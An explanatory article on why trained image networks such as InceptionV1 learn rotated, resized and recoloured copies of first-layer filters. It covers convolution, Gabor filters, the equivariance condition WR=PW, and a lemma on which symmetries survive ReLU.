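# Repeated filters in the first layer of image networks: copies across rotation, scale and hue

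## What a first-layer filter is and what training makes of it

A neural network that classifies photographs starts with a layer of small filters, which are grids of numbers that it multiplies with one patch of pixels after another. Training sets the numbers. Side by side, many of the trained filters look like copies of one pattern, rotated, resized or recoloured. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported at least some repetition of this kind in every model trained on natural images that they had studied. "Equivariance" means that transforming an input changes the output in a fixed, predictable way. They call it naturally occurring because the copies appear during training, without a designer putting them there.

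Researchers have found such copies in many layers. The first layer is the easiest to examine because people can view its filters as pictures.

### How a filter works

A digital colour photograph consists of three grids of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue in each pixel. A grey pixel has the same value in all three grids; a yellow one has high values for red and green and a low value for blue. These grids are the three channels of the input.

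A filter is a much smaller grid, and its numbers are its weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats this until it has covered the whole picture, an operation called convolution. MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of course notes, gives an example with a single row of ten black (0) and white (1) pixels and a filter with two weights, −1 and +1.

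| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At position 3 the filter covers a black pixel and a white one, so the sum is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. At position 4 both pixels are white, so the sum is 0. At position 1 the filter extends past the edge of the row, and the missing pixel counts as 0, which is called padding. The output is 1 wherever the row changes from dark to bright, −1 wherever it changes from bright to dark, and 0 where nothing changes.

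The last line of the table shows the output after ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Image networks typically apply it to the output of every filter. Here it sets both −1s to zero, so the output no longer shows the bright-to-dark steps. To detect those steps too, the network needs a second filter with the weights +1 and −1.

A network also doesn't have to compute the sum at every position. The spacing between the positions it uses is called the stride. With a stride of 2, the network would apply this filter only at positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the ten pixels would yield five numbers.

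For a colour picture the filter has one small grid per colour, and the sum runs over all three. Lecture notes from the University of Pisa write this out in full; with a stride $s$ added, the output at position $(i,j)$ is

$$a_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} K_{m,n,c}\; x_{si+m,\;sj+n,\;c}$$

where $x$ is a pixel value, $K$ a weight, $c$ the colour, and $m$ and $n$ the place within the filter. The bias $b$ is one further learned number, which raises or lowers all the outputs of that filter together. One filter produces one grid of outputs, and that grid is also known as a channel: a layer with 64 filters turns the three colour channels into 64 new ones.

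Strictly speaking, this sum is a correlation in signal-processing terms. A true convolution rotates the filter by 180 degrees first. As MIT points out, the difference doesn't matter in practice, because a network that needed the rotated filter could learn it.

### Gabor filters

The University of Minnesota lecture slides *Convolutional Neural Networks* describe first-layer filters as local image templates, often of oriented edges and opposing colours. Their example is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels.

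The oriented edges come close to a function that Dennis Gabor introduced in 1946 for one-dimensional signals and that Gösta Granlund later made popular for images. MIT's *Filter Banks*, a textbook chapter, builds it by multiplying a wave, which would fill the whole plane with stripes, by a Gaussian bump, which is high in the middle and falls away on all sides. What remains is a striped patch that fades out from its centre. In a common form that also allows the patch to be longer than it is wide, the weight at the point $(x,y)$ is

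$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

The orientation $\theta$ rotates the whole picture. The stripes are vertical at 0 degrees, because the wave then varies only from left to right, and horizontal at 90 degrees. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.

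The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes sideways while the fading patch stays in place, which can change the look of a small filter considerably. In a filter seven pixels across, with upright stripes of wavelength 6 pixels and a bump of width $\sigma = 1.5$, a phase of 0 gives a middle row of weights of −0.14, −0.21, 0.40, 1, 0.40, −0.21, −0.14. This is a bright line with a dark margin on either side. A phase of −90 degrees gives 0, −0.36, −0.69, 0, 0.69, 0.36, 0, which is a step from dark to bright, a smoother version of the two-weight filter above. A phase of 180 degrees reverses the signs of the phase-0 weights, giving a dark line with bright margins.

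The two rows also respond differently to a patch of plain grey. The weights of the step add up to zero, so it gives no output, but those of the bright line add up to 1.12, so it gives some. According to the MIT textbook, the step version always sums to zero, while the line version sums to approximately zero only if the bump is wide enough, which is often impossible in a grid of seven pixels.

The width $\sigma$ sets how far the patch extends before it fades. Increasing it at a fixed wavelength makes more stripes visible. The elongation $\gamma$ controls how far the patch stretches along its stripes. The patch is round at $\gamma = 1$ and twice as long as it is wide at $\gamma = 0.5$.

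A resized copy of a Gabor filter therefore needs its wavelength and width to change by the same factor. Doubling both gives the same pattern at twice the size, while doubling only the wavelength gives a different pattern with fewer stripes. Engineers used this when they designed sets of Gabor filters by hand. One arrangement in the MIT chapter spaces the filters so that they are all rotated and scaled versions of each other, which lets the set cover the range of stripe widths and directions that occur in images.

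### Colour-contrast filters

A plain Gabor filter has the same pattern in its red, green and blue grids, and so it registers brightness and ignores hue. Colour-contrast filters do the reverse. Olah and colleagues describe them as units that detect one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. An idealised one needs only a small addition to the Gabor formula, a separate multiplier for each colour:

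$$w(x,y,c) = h_c \; g(x,y)$$

For $g$, take the step from the example above, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. For the multipliers $h$, take −½ for red, −½ for green and 1 for blue. On the right, the filter has positive weights for blue and negative weights for red and green. On the left, all the signs switch. Red and green light together make yellow, so the picture of this filter is yellow on the left and blue on the right.

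A patch that is yellow on the left and blue on the right gives a positive product at every pixel, and the largest sum possible for colours of that strength. The mirrored patch gives a negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero. A black-and-white edge also gives zero, because the three multipliers sum to zero and so grey pixels contribute nothing. A uniformly blue patch gives zero because its two halves cancel. The filter has an orientation and a size, like any Gabor filter, and the multipliers also give it a hue, which can vary from one filter to another. Trained filters match these formulas only roughly.

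### InceptionV1 and its first layer

Most of the detailed evidence on repeated filters comes from one network, InceptionV1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues describe in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). They designed it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The version they entered, under the team name GoogLeNet, has 22 layers with weights. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. An ensemble of seven such networks took first place, and its five best guesses left out the right category for 6.67 per cent of the test pictures.

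The network takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and first subtracts an average value from it. Its first layer has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 147 weights and the layer has 9,408, excluding biases. The stride is 2, so each filter produces a channel of 112 by 112 outputs, to which the network then applies ReLU. A filter covers about a thousandth of the picture's area at a time, which is far too small to contain a dog or a car but large enough for a short piece of an edge or a change of colour.

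Training sets all of these weights in InceptionV1, whose design does not specify Gabor filters. Szegedy and colleagues contrast it with an older model by Thomas Serre and others, which was inspired by the primate visual cortex and used fixed Gabor filters of several sizes.

Its training pictures varied in some of the same ways as the filters. The team kept changing its methods in the months before the competition and declined to name a single best one, but it recommended cropping patches that cover 8 to 100 per cent of a photograph, so that the same object appears at many sizes. It also found that distorting colour and lighting helped to some extent. The paper does not mention rotating the training images.

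### Why these weights make pictures and later ones do not

Each weight in the first layer belongs to one pixel position and to red, green or blue. A filter of 7 by 7 by 3 numbers therefore has the same format as a small colour photograph, and a computer can display it as one after shifting the scale, for example so that zero appears as medium grey and negative weights appear darker. The resulting picture also shows what the filter responds to most strongly, because among all patches of equal overall contrast, the one proportional to the weights produces the largest weighted sum.

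Second-layer filters can't be viewed this way. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that a filter has one grid of weights for each input channel, and that layers beyond the first have too many input channels to show as colours. InceptionV1 is an extreme case because the filters after its first layer are a single pixel wide and 64 channels deep, so a faithful picture of one would be a dot in 64 primary colours. The channels are also harder to interpret. An input channel in the first layer might be "red", but one in the second is "the output of filter 23", and nobody can interpret a weight on that without knowing what filter 23 detects.

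One way around this is to compress the many channels into three and display those in colour, which shows whether the weights have some spatial order but little about what they do in the network. Another is to multiply the weights of successive layers together to get back towards the pixels, ignoring the ReLUs in between. Voss and colleagues show that this second method can mislead. Some units deeper in InceptionV1 detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. In the multiplied weights the two cases cancel, so an influence that is strong in the working network almost disappears from the diagram. First-layer filters can be viewed without either step.

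### From noise to copies

Networks of this kind usually start from random weights. Displayed as pictures, the layer's 64 filters then look like squares of coloured static, and no two are alike. If each filter has 147 independent random weights, the correlation between any two (1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation) would typically be about 0.08 above or below zero. Among the 2,016 possible pairs, even one correlation beyond 0.35 in either direction would be rare.

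Training then changes each weight in small steps, in whatever direction reduces classification errors. Convolution applies the same filter at every position in the picture, but it does not require different filters to be alike. Each filter has its own 147 weights, and the training loss contains no term that favors similarity between filters. One could reasonably have expected 64 unrelated patterns, since a second version of a pattern occupies a filter that might have been used for a new one.

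Olah and colleagues displayed the trained first-layer filters of a later version of InceptionV1, from the TF-Slim software library, because its weights are cleaner than the original's. Many of these filters differ from each other only in rotation, scale and hue.

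## What it means for a set of filters to be equivariant

To call two filters copies is to compare their weights. Equivariance concerns the outputs: when someone rotates the picture, the outputs of the copies trade places, in the same way whatever the picture shows. A function $f$ is equivariant to a set of transformations if

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every transformation $g$ in the set. On the left, $g$ changes the input before $f$ processes it. On the right, $f$ processes the original input and $g$ then changes the result.

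The letter $g$ stands for two operations, one on the input $x$ and one on the output $f(x)$. These can look quite different, since $x$ may be a picture and $f(x)$ a list of four numbers, so Cohen and Welling (2016) give them separate symbols in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*. For a given transformation, the operation on the outputs must be the same for every input. The output operations must also combine as the transformations do. Two quarter turns of the picture make a half turn, so applying the quarter-turn operation to the outputs twice must give the same result as applying the half-turn operation once.

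Invariance is the special case in which the operation on the outputs does nothing, so $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$. A dog classifier, for example, should be invariant to mirroring because a mirrored dog is still a dog. In the layers before the final answer, invariance can discard too much information. Four short edges may form a square or a row of parallel strokes, and a layer that only counted edges would give the same output for both.

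### Shifting the picture

Every convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts. In the row of ten pixels from the previous section, the filter with weights −1 and +1 gave an output of 1 at positions 3 and 7, where the row changed from dark to bright. If the row moves one pixel to the right, those outputs move to positions 4 and 8. The $g$ on the left side of the equation moves the pixels, and the $g$ on the right side moves the outputs.

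Shifting the picture shifts a filter's output by the same amount, whatever the filter's weights. A filter with weights $K_m$ has output $a_i=\sum_m K_m x_{i+m}$ at position $i$. Shifting the picture by $t$ pixels puts $x_{i-t}$ where $x_i$ was, so the new output is $\sum_m K_m x_{i+m-t}=a_{i-t}$, the old output from $t$ places back. Training can't change this, because it follows from using the same filter at every position.

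A stride larger than 1 weakens equivariance to shifts. With a stride of 2, which skips every other position, the original row gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 after ReLU. Shifting the row by two pixels gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, the same values moved one place to the right. Shifting it by one pixel gives five zeros, because both dark-to-bright steps now fall on positions that the network skips. Olah and colleagues set strides and similar complications aside when they describe convolutional networks as equivariant to shifts.

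Convolution does not guarantee equivariance to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated picture gives the same grid of outputs as rotating the filter the opposite way, applying it to the original picture, and then rotating the result. For example, if a picture is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, a filter for edges with the bright side on top produces the grid that a filter for edges with the bright side on the right produces on the original, turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. If the layer contains both filters, the unturned grid was already among its outputs for the original picture, in another channel. Cohen and Welling conclude that when an ordinary network learns rotated copies of a filter, its stack of channels is equivariant, although the individual channels are not.

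### Four edge filters

The exchange between channels is easier to follow on a single patch. Take a filter of 3 by 3 pixels that detects an edge with its bright side on the right, and turn it anticlockwise by 90 degrees three times. The bright side is then on the right, top, left and bottom:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad
\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad
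\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\quad
\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A patch with three 1s in its right column and 0s elsewhere gives the outputs (3, 0, −3, 0), which ReLU turns into (3, 0, 0, 0). Rotating the patch 90 degrees anticlockwise moves the 1s to the top row, and the outputs become (0, 3, 0, −3), or (0, 3, 0, 0) after ReLU. Each output has moved one place to the right in the list, and the last one has moved to the front.

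The same rule works for untidy patches. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&5&9\\1&4&7\\0&3&6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}9&7&6\\5&4&3\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

where the arrow is again a quarter turn anticlockwise. The patch on the left gives (19, 7, −19, −7) and the one on the right gives (−7, 19, 7, −19). After ReLU these become (19, 7, 0, 0) and (0, 19, 7, 0). Anyone who knew the outputs for the first patch could write down those for the second without seeing it.

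Matrices turn this into a condition that one can check on the weights alone. Write each filter's nine weights as one row of a matrix $W$, which is then 4 by 9, and write the patch as a column $x$ of nine pixel values, so that $Wx$ is the list of four outputs. Let $R$ be the 9 by 9 matrix that moves the pixel values to their places after a quarter turn, and let $P$ be the permutation matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

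which reorders the four outputs as described. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. The outputs for the turned patch are $WRx$, and the reordered outputs for the original patch are $PWx$. The two agree for every possible patch exactly when

$$WR=PW.$$

The rows of $WR$ are the filters rotated back by 90 degrees, and the rows of $PW$ are the original filters in a different order. The equation $WR = PW$ therefore holds when rotating all the filters gives the same set of filters. For the first layer of InceptionV1, $W$ would have 64 rows and 147 columns. $R$ can also represent a reflection or a change of hue.

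Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Steerable CNNs*, state the condition in the same form and draw this case, in which a quarter turn shifts four channels cyclically. Olah and colleagues apply the definition to ten rotated curve detectors from deeper in InceptionV1. Here $f$ gives the ten outputs at one position, and $g$ rotates the picture around that position on one side of the equation and reorders the ten units on the other. They claim only that the equation holds approximately.

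The biases have to match too. If the right-hand filter had a bias of −1 and the others had none, the first patch would give an output of 2 and the turned patch an output of 3, so reordering the outputs for one patch could not produce the outputs for the other. Cohen and Welling's designed networks therefore use the same bias for every filter in a family.

### Steerable pairs: fewer filters, until ReLU

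In the example, the third and fourth filters are the first and second with their signs reversed, so half of the family is redundant before ReLU. The right and top filters alone give outputs $(a,b)$, which become $(-b,a)$ when the patch is turned. This fixed rule works for every patch, so it meets the general definition of equivariance. But the rule is a mixture of the outputs with a minus sign, and such a mixture doesn't require any filter to have a copy.

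Mixtures can handle far more than quarter turns. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, built filters at any orientation by adding up a few fixed basis filters in varying proportions. Such filters are called steerable. The simplest example, which Simoncelli and Farid (1996) set out in *Steerable Wedge Filters for Local Orientation Analysis*, is a smooth edge filter, the slope of a Gaussian bump in one direction. If $G_{0}$ is this filter in one direction and $G_{90}$ its copy turned by 90 degrees, then the copy at any angle $\theta$ is

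$$G_\theta=\cos\theta\;G_{0}+\sin\theta\;G_{90}.$$

At 30 degrees the proportions are 0.87 and 0.5. The formula works because the weights vary as a cosine around any circle centred on the filter, and a shifted cosine is a weighted sum of a cosine and a sine. Since a filter's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, the rotated filter's output combines the two original filters' outputs in the same proportions. Two filters can therefore cover every angle, not just the quarter turns covered by the family of four.

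Filters that respond to a narrower range of angles need more basis filters. Simoncelli and Farid used a set of ten to map the edge directions around a point, but it blurred together the arms of a cross and the sides of a corner, while a set of eighteen separated them. *Deformable kernels for early vision* extends the idea to sizes as well as angles, and gives a method for finding the small set of basis functions that best approximates a given family.

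Cohen and Welling classify all 3 by 3 filters for one colour by how rotations and reflections change them. Each filter has nine free numbers. Three describe patterns that a quarter turn leaves unchanged, two describe patterns whose signs it reverses, and four describe two pairs of patterns, with a quarter turn mixing the patterns within each pair. The edge filters here come from these pairs.

The result is different with ReLU. The table gives the outputs for the bright-column patch and its three turned versions, for the whole family and for just the right and top filters.

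| Bright side of the patch | Four filters | Four filters, after ReLU | Pair | Pair, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (3, 0, −3, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Top | (0, 3, 0, −3) | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Left | (−3, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, −3, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

After ReLU, the pair gives (0, 0) both for a patch with its bright side on the left and for a completely black patch. When both patches are turned by 180 degrees, the first gives (3, 0) and the black patch still gives (0, 0). A rule for half turns would therefore have to convert (0, 0) into both (3, 0) and (0, 0). No rule, however complicated, can do this, because ReLU has removed the information that distinguished the two patches.

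Adding a bias of 5 to both filters would avoid this problem. The pair's outputs would become (8, 5), (5, 8), (2, 5) and (5, 2), which are all positive, so ReLU would leave them unchanged. The mixture would then survive for patches in this range of brightness, but only because ReLU has no effect on them. The layer would be computing only weighted sums, which the next layer could have included in its own.

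### The ReLU lemma

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, work out which rules can survive ReLU. Suppose a transformation of the picture changes the outputs by a matrix $A$ before ReLU and by a matrix $B$ after it, both of them invertible, which means that one can undo them. If

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax)=B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\quad\text{for every list of numbers }x,$$

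then $A=B$, and this matrix is a permutation combined with a rescaling of each number by a positive factor.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give an elementary proof. It feeds simple lists into the equation.

1. Let $x$ be −1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. ReLU sets it to zero, so the right side is zero. The left side is the ReLU of one column of $A$ with its signs reversed, and it can be zero only if that column has no negative numbers. This goes for every column.
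2. Now let $x$ be +1 in one place and 0 elsewhere. The left side is the matching column of $A$, which ReLU leaves as it is because nothing in it is negative. The right side is the same column of $B$. The two matrices are therefore equal.
3. Suppose one row of $A$ had two positive numbers, $p$ and $q$. Choose $x$ to be $-q$ where the row has $p$, and $p$ where it has $q$. On the left the row gives $-pq+qp=0$. On the right ReLU first removes the $-q$, so the row gives $qp$, which is positive. The two sides disagree, so a row has at most one positive number.

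Since $A$ is invertible, no row or column can be all zeros, and each has exactly one positive entry, so $A$ is a permutation with positive scaling factors.

In the third step, a rule that adds two outputs fails because a negative output and a positive one can cancel before ReLU but not after it. The first step rules out minus signs. Positive factors are allowed, because doubling a number gives the same result before ReLU as after it. A copy's weights and bias may therefore all be larger than its partner's by the same factor, and the next layer can compensate by giving the copy's output less weight.

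The lemma assumes that the outputs can take every combination of values. The four edge filters don't satisfy this, because before ReLU the third filter's output is always the negative of the first's. Their rule after ReLU must still be $P$, because each filter can be the only one with a positive output, as in the table, and $P$ is the only matrix that takes (3, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 0), and so on round the circle.

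A half turn reverses the signs of an edge filter. After ReLU, the original filter misses edges that the reversed one detects, so a family of edge filters needs sign-reversed copies. Bökman and Kahl illustrate this with a network that takes a single number $x$ and should output $|x|$. It must give the same answer for $x$ and $-x$. With a single ReLU unit between input and output, the only layer that respects this symmetry has a weight of zero, so the network always outputs 0. With two units of weight 1 and −1, the sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $|x|$, and reversing the sign of $x$ swaps the outputs of the two units.

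The choice between copies and mixtures matters even when both hold the same information. If two filters are mirror images of each other, mirroring the patch swaps their outputs, for example from (1, 3) to (3, 1). A layer could instead have one filter that computes the sum of these outputs and another that computes their difference. Their outputs would be (4, −2) for the original patch and (4, 2) for the mirrored one. ReLU turns (4, −2) into (4, 0) and leaves (4, 2) unchanged. But a patch whose original outputs were (2, 2) also gives (4, 0), both before and after mirroring, so again no rule can determine the mirrored patch's outputs from the original's. *Coordinate Independent Convolutional Networks* (2021) makes the general argument that swapping two channels is compatible with applying ReLU to each separately, while the sum-and-difference version is not, although the two are equivalent for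 weighted sums.

Copies take up more channels, at least when there are few transformations and the filters could be steered instead. In networks with equivariance built in, copies need one channel per transformation, according to *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019). A general pattern therefore needs four channels for quarter turns, or eight if reflections are included.

The result depends on ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues list which rules pass through several other functions that networks could apply to their outputs:

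| Function applied to each output | Rules that pass through it |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible mixture |
| ReLU | Reordering, with positive factors |
| Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them | The same as ReLU |
| Sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | Reordering only |
| Bell curve centred on zero | Reordering, with sign changes |

A network with a bell curve as its activation function would not need sign-reversed edge filters, because the curve has the same height at $-a$ and $a$. Copies of a filter can differ in strength with ReLU, but not with a sigmoid.

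Godfrey and colleagues also tested the lemma on a small five-layer network trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories. They transformed the outputs of one layer just before ReLU, froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 rounds to see how much accuracy they could recover. The network lost significantly less accuracy when the outputs were randomly reordered and multiplied by positive factors than when they were mixed by a random rotation. The later layers could exactly undo the reordering and scaling by adjusting their own weights, but they could not do this for the rotation.

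The lemma also gives some reason to study single filters, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and so distinguishes individual units from mixtures of them. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this as a justification for the habit of interpreting individual units. In their experiments, moving from single units to mixtures did not make networks less interpretable when no function like ReLU was applied to the outputs concerned. The lemma can't establish that a trained network follows any rule, which is a separate question about training.

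### Round filters and incomplete families

A round filter, such as one with a bright centre and a dark surround, looks the same after every turn. Its $P$ is therefore the number 1, and it satisfies $WR=PW$ by being invariant. A bright line falls between the round filter and the edge filter, because it looks the same after a half turn. Its family for quarter turns has only two members, one vertical and one horizontal, and each quarter turn swaps them.

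Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, ran a round filter and an edge filter over all 65,536 pictures of 4 by 4 black or white pixels. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a simplified version of a filter's outputs for a picture determined its outputs for the rotated picture. The round filter scored 1 for rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The edge filter scored 1 at 180 degrees, where its output only changes sign, but 0.195 at 90 and 270 degrees. They note that a test would have reported a large error at 180 degrees if it had assumed that the outputs rotate with the picture and don't otherwise change. A test therefore needs either the correct rule for how the outputs change or a method that doesn't require one. A single edge filter loses its equivariance to 180-degree rotations at the next step, ReLU, which sets negative outputs to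 zero.

A layer can therefore be equivariant without containing two filters that resemble each other. For example, a layer of 64 round filters would be exactly equivariant to quarter turns. Training is unlikely to produce such a layer by accident, because the symmetry leaves each filter with few free numbers. A 3 by 3 filter that stays the same under quarter turns has three instead of nine (one for the centre, one shared by the corners and one shared by the other four pixels), and a 7 by 7 filter in three colours has 39 instead of 147. Bökman and Kahl describe the general case for mirroring, in which some filters are symmetric and the rest have mirrored copies. A count of copies should therefore treat a symmetric filter as consistent with equivariance, even if no other filter matches it.

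Families in trained networks are often incomplete. Without the bottom filter, the other three give (0, 0, 0) after ReLU for the patch with its bright side at the bottom, the same as for a black patch. No rule can then predict the outputs after a quarter turn, because the two patches have the same outputs before the turn and different ones after it. Mirroring left and right still has a valid rule, which swaps the right and left filters and leaves the top filter alone. These three filters are therefore equivariant to mirroring but not to quarter turns, so the definition has to name its transformations.

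Olah and colleagues count families with such "holes" as examples of equivariance, though they acknowledge that these don't match the definition exactly. That is reasonable for a trained network, where no two filters are exact copies anyway, but it makes equivariance a matter of degree. One can measure it as the difference between $f(g\cdot x)$ and $g\cdot f(x)$, averaged over many patches, or as the share of filters whose rotated version has a close match in the layer.

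### Sizes and angles that do not fit

Rotating a pattern by 90 degrees four times restores it, and applying the corresponding permutation four times restores the original order of the filters. Repeated doubling never brings a pattern back to its original size, and any finite set of resized filters has a largest member whose doubled copy is not in the set. No permutation of the filters can therefore describe doubling exactly.

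In a first layer, rescaling quickly reaches its limit. The Gabor filter from the previous section had a wavelength of 6 pixels and a width of $\sigma=1.5$, and its Gaussian bump fell to 0.14 of its peak at the edge of a 7-pixel window. Doubling the filter's size gives a wavelength of 12 pixels and $\sigma=3$. The bump would then still be at 0.61 of its peak at the window's edge, and the copy would need a 13-pixel window to fade as fully as the original. Halving the original gives a wavelength of 3 pixels, which still fits, but halving it again gives 1.5, and a stripe pattern needs at least two pixels per wavelength, one bright and one dark. In steps of a factor of two, only the original and the half-size copy fit, though smaller steps would allow a few more sizes.

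Olah and colleagues usually find scaled copies of a feature in different layers, with small circles in early layers and large circles in later ones, because later units cover more of the picture. An equation about the outputs of one layer does not cover these copies. Within the first layer, we can require only a partial match, in which each filter has an enlarged copy if the enlarged pattern would still fit in the filter's window.

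The window's edges cause a similar problem for shifts. Cohen and Welling leave shifts out when they set the condition for a single patch, because a shift moves part of the pattern out of the window and brings in unknown pixels. Convolution handles shifts by moving the window.

For rotations the obstacle is the pixel grid. A quarter turn puts every pixel exactly where another one was. A turn of 45 degrees leaves most of them between places, and the result depends on how one fills the gaps. For the edge filter with the bright side on the right, one could move the eight outer weights one step round the centre, or use the steering formula on the right and top filters, which gives

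$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad 0.71\times\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\-1&0&1\\-2&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both are sensible diagonal edge filters. Their correlation is 0.94, so two people searching a layer for "the 45-degree copy" would look for slightly different filters. A claim about copies at such angles needs a stated tolerance.

The pixel grid affects even filters designed to be round. *GMR-Conv* (2025) describes a network whose filters consist of smooth rings, and compares the outputs of an early layer for test pictures turned to 12 different angles. The outputs were more uniform than those of an ordinary network, but they still varied in a strict pattern that repeated every 90 degrees. A coarse grid can also damage the filters themselves. To avoid this, Simoncelli and Farid drew theirs on a 63-by-63 grid, then repeatedly blurred and shrank them to 7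 by 7, the size of a first-layer filter in InceptionV1.

Strides add another mismatch across the whole picture. When a layer with a stride of 2 processes a picture of even width, it usually starts at the left edge and stops just short of the right one, so the positions it uses in a mirrored picture aren't the mirror images of those it uses in the original. Bökman and Kahl trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, with an extra penalty for treating a photograph and its mirror image differently. The relative difference between the two outputs was 0.0695 on pictures 224 pixels wide and 0.00235 on pictures 225 pixels wide. InceptionV1 also takes pictures 224 pixels wide and uses a stride of 2, so even perfectly matched copies in its first layer would leave a small error over the whole picture.

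### Random filters

If each weight in an untrained layer is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, a given filter is exactly as likely as its rotated version, because rotation only moves the weights to other positions. Bökman and Kahl call this distribution of filters invariant, meaning that a randomly drawn filter has the same distribution after it is transformed.

In a layer of 64 random filters, a filter rotated by a quarter turn doesn't closely match any filter in the layer. The best correlation is usually only about 0.2, and getting one above 0.9 by chance would take more than $10^{50}$ random filters, so the layer is far from satisfying $WR=PW$.

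Some crude measurements would not show that a layer's filters lack rotated copies. For example, the sum of the squared outputs of all 64 random filters, before ReLU, depends mainly on a patch's contrast and only weakly on its direction, so rotating the patch typically changes the sum by about a quarter. With thousands of random filters, the sum would barely change, and the layer would appear nearly rotation-invariant by this measure.

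The distribution's invariance is a property of all the layers that chance might have produced, so it doesn't guarantee that any single layer satisfies $WR=PW$. Training could likewise favour no direction on average over many runs and still leave some directions missing from each network, unless something else about training makes the filters within one network match.

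## Rotated, resized and sign-reversed copies in InceptionV1

The best-known evidence for copies in a trained first layer is Olah and colleagues' picture of the 64 TF-Slim filters. They did not count the copies or calculate how closely any two filters match, so this part of their case depends on readers judging the similarity by eye.

Others had made the same observation by eye. In *Harmonic Networks*, Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2016) wrote that, on close inspection, many filters in a first layer are rotated, scaled and shifted copies of one another. They asked why a network should waste computation learning these copies, but also said that the rotation equivariance an ordinary network acquires is difficult to quantify. In *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, Theodosis and Ba (2022) picked out two filters in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 that "seem to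 be rotated versions of one another". A layer of 64 filters has 2,016 pairs, and anyone who looks for resemblances among them will probably find a few. Olah and colleagues warn that qualitative researchers should worry about fooling themselves.

### How the picture is sorted

Training leaves the filters in an arbitrary order. Olah and colleagues sorted them by the first principal component of the weights between the first and second layers. Each of InceptionV1's 64 second-layer units has one weight for each of the 64 first-layer filters. These weights form a table with one row per filter and one column per second-layer unit. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from row to row. This sum gives each filter a single score, and the picture shows the filters in order of score.

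Filters that the second layer uses in similar ways get similar scores and end up near each other. The sorting doesn't use the filters' appearance, so it can't place two filters together because they look alike. But a single score can't arrange filters by angle, size and hue at once, and two filters can have similar scores for unrelated reasons. The order makes the picture easier to read, but it doesn't test whether any filters are copies.

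### The cleaner version of the network

The original InceptionV1 also has mostly Gabor and colour-contrast filters in its first layer, but they are messier. Olah and colleagues guess that the TF-Slim version has cleaner weights because it includes batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales each channel's outputs during training to a standard mean and spread over a batch of pictures. They think this gave the first layer cleaner gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight during training. Gradients reach the first layer only after passing back through all the later ones, and if they arrive weak or noisy, part of the random starting pattern can remain in the weights. Szegedy and colleagues had the same concern in 2014, and attached two extra classifiers partway up the network during training to strengthen the signal.

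A messy first layer may also hurt performance only slightly. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. The deep networks did almost as well as networks in which every layer was trained, because their later layers compensated.

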